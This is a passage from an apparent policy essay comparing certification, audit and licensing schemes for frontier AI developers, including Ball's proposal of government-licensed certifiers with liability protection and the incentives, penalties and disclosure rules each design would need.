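This objection is hard to settle. For example, a standard might require developers to monitor how people use their models, which is often impossible with open models because anyone can download them. The rule would exclude competitors, but it might also address a real danger, since a criminal can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rule, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the main reason was to exclude competitors or to reduce that danger. Outsiders could trust the rule more if people with no stake in any developer had written it.

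### Certifiers with a government licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme with more legal force. A government commission would license several private certifiers, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one, which would audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing its models.

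Ball argues that nobody sues a phone company when a fraudster uses a telephone, and that AI will have at least as many uses as the telephone. He also thinks juries are poorly suited to writing safety standards. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so a victim of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could still sue.

Legal protection is a strong reason for developers to join a certification scheme, because it could be worth far more to them than a logo. But it would also attract unsafe developers, which expect the most lawsuits. If the certifiers were lax, the public would be worse off than with no badge, because victims of misuse would lose their right to sue and gain nothing in return.

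Ball's main safeguard is that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year and losing the protection would cost it $200 million. The developer should avoid the lenient certifier if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 5%. The chance could easily be lower if the commission acted only after disasters, so the commission would have to inspect certifiers regularly and punish carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone.

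The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. With six developers and two certifiers, revoking one licence could remove protection from half of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument and says it is meant for serious misconduct.

### The five questions applied

| Design | Who may refuse? | Who pays the checker? | What is public about refusals? | What does an incident trigger? | What does a false claim cost? |
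|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audits | The auditor | The developer at lower levels; someone else from AAL-3 | A summary of the auditor's conclusions and of what the audit left out | A review and possibly a lower rating | An unfavourable report; no set fine |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certification body | The developer | Usually nothing | The developer's own procedure for handling problems | Possible loss of the certificate |
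| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, as there is no badge to refuse | Varies; METR takes no payment | Evaluators' reports, with some redactions or delays | No announced rule | Exposure in a published report |
| Developers' standards body | Undecided | Probably its members | Undecided | A report under common rules | Undecided |
| Licensed certifiers | Each certifier, but a developer can try another | Probably the developer | No rule proposed | Possible loss of legal protection | Loss of legal protection if the developer was deceitful |

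The public would not reliably learn about refusals under any of the designs. This matters most where a developer can choose its checker, as it can under Ball's proposal and the September 2026 accord. Suppose three certifiers decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a particular unsafe developer. If the developer applies to all three, there is a 49% chance that at least one will accept it. If it had to publish every application and its result, customers would see the refusals next to the certificate.

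Auditors may also let a company correct its faults before they publish. Brundage and colleagues expect this, and it is good for safety, but it means that most published reports will be favourable. Performance Track had the same problem after its staff helped weak applicants pass. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing both its initial findings and the company's fixes, after a short delay if disclosing a fault would help an attacker.

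The penalty for a false claim would have to be very large to deter anyone. If a badge brings a developer $100 million in contracts and a lie has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. TRUSTe paid only $200,000 in its settlement. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading AI companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so a $200,000 fine would make no difference to those companies. Of the five designs, only Ball's sets out a penalty that could be large enough, and it would apply only after somebody suffered harm and proved the deceit in court.

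The right response to an incident is harder to design. A badge for AI developers could go inactive after a break-in until outsiders had investigated, as VPP membership does after a death. But a company can hide a break-in more easily than a factory can hide a death, and automatic suspension would give it a reason to do so. A scheme could treat suspension as routine, let companies that report promptly keep their standing, and expel any company that conceals an incident.

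### Starting low and tightening

Strict entry rules usually mean few members, as the participation paradox at the EPA suggests. This is less of a problem for frontier AI, because about six members would cover the leading developers. The cost of an AAL-2 audit would be trivial for most of them. It might be a burden for a start-up, but Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups.

The small number of developers also makes a missing badge more informative than it was at Performance Track, because every leading AI developer would know about a prominent badge and could afford the audit. If five of the six held it, people could reasonably ask whether the sixth was hiding poor safety performance. A missing badge would be much weaker evidence of this if competitors ran the scheme. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body, so Meta's absence from such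 a body could reflect that disagreement rather than a poor safety record.

There is still a good case for starting with a low barrier. NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems, and they could not all provide deep audits at once. Early audits would train more people and show which tests predict trouble. A strict standard written today might also force developers to spend years passing tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing. Hassabis's plan would address this by making testing compulsory only after the tests had been shown to work.

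The danger is that the barrier stays low. Performance Track never opened its higher tier, and Energy Star's standard for DVD players went out of date. AI changes much faster than DVD players, so an AI standard could become too easy within months. Members have little reason to vote for a harder test once they have qualified, and even less when they are about to release a new model.

Older schemes tended to become stricter when outsiders applied pressure, as GAO did to Energy Star and Home Depot did to the forestry industry. An AI scheme could reduce the need for such pressure by publishing a timetable for raising its standard at the start, for example AAL-1 in the first year and AAL-2 from the second, and by giving an independent board the power to change it. Certificates should expire after a year or less, so that every holder must meet the current standard. Each badge should display its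 level and date. Otherwise, a company with a three-week test from last year would look the same as one with auditors permanently on site.

Large buyers and insurers could also supply the pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from the AI companies they buy from, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers charge less to developers that undergo credible assessments. A government department could announce a date after which it will buy frontier AI only from developers with a current AAL-2 audit. It should raise the required level as its contracts grow, because larger contracts would make the badge worth more to developers.
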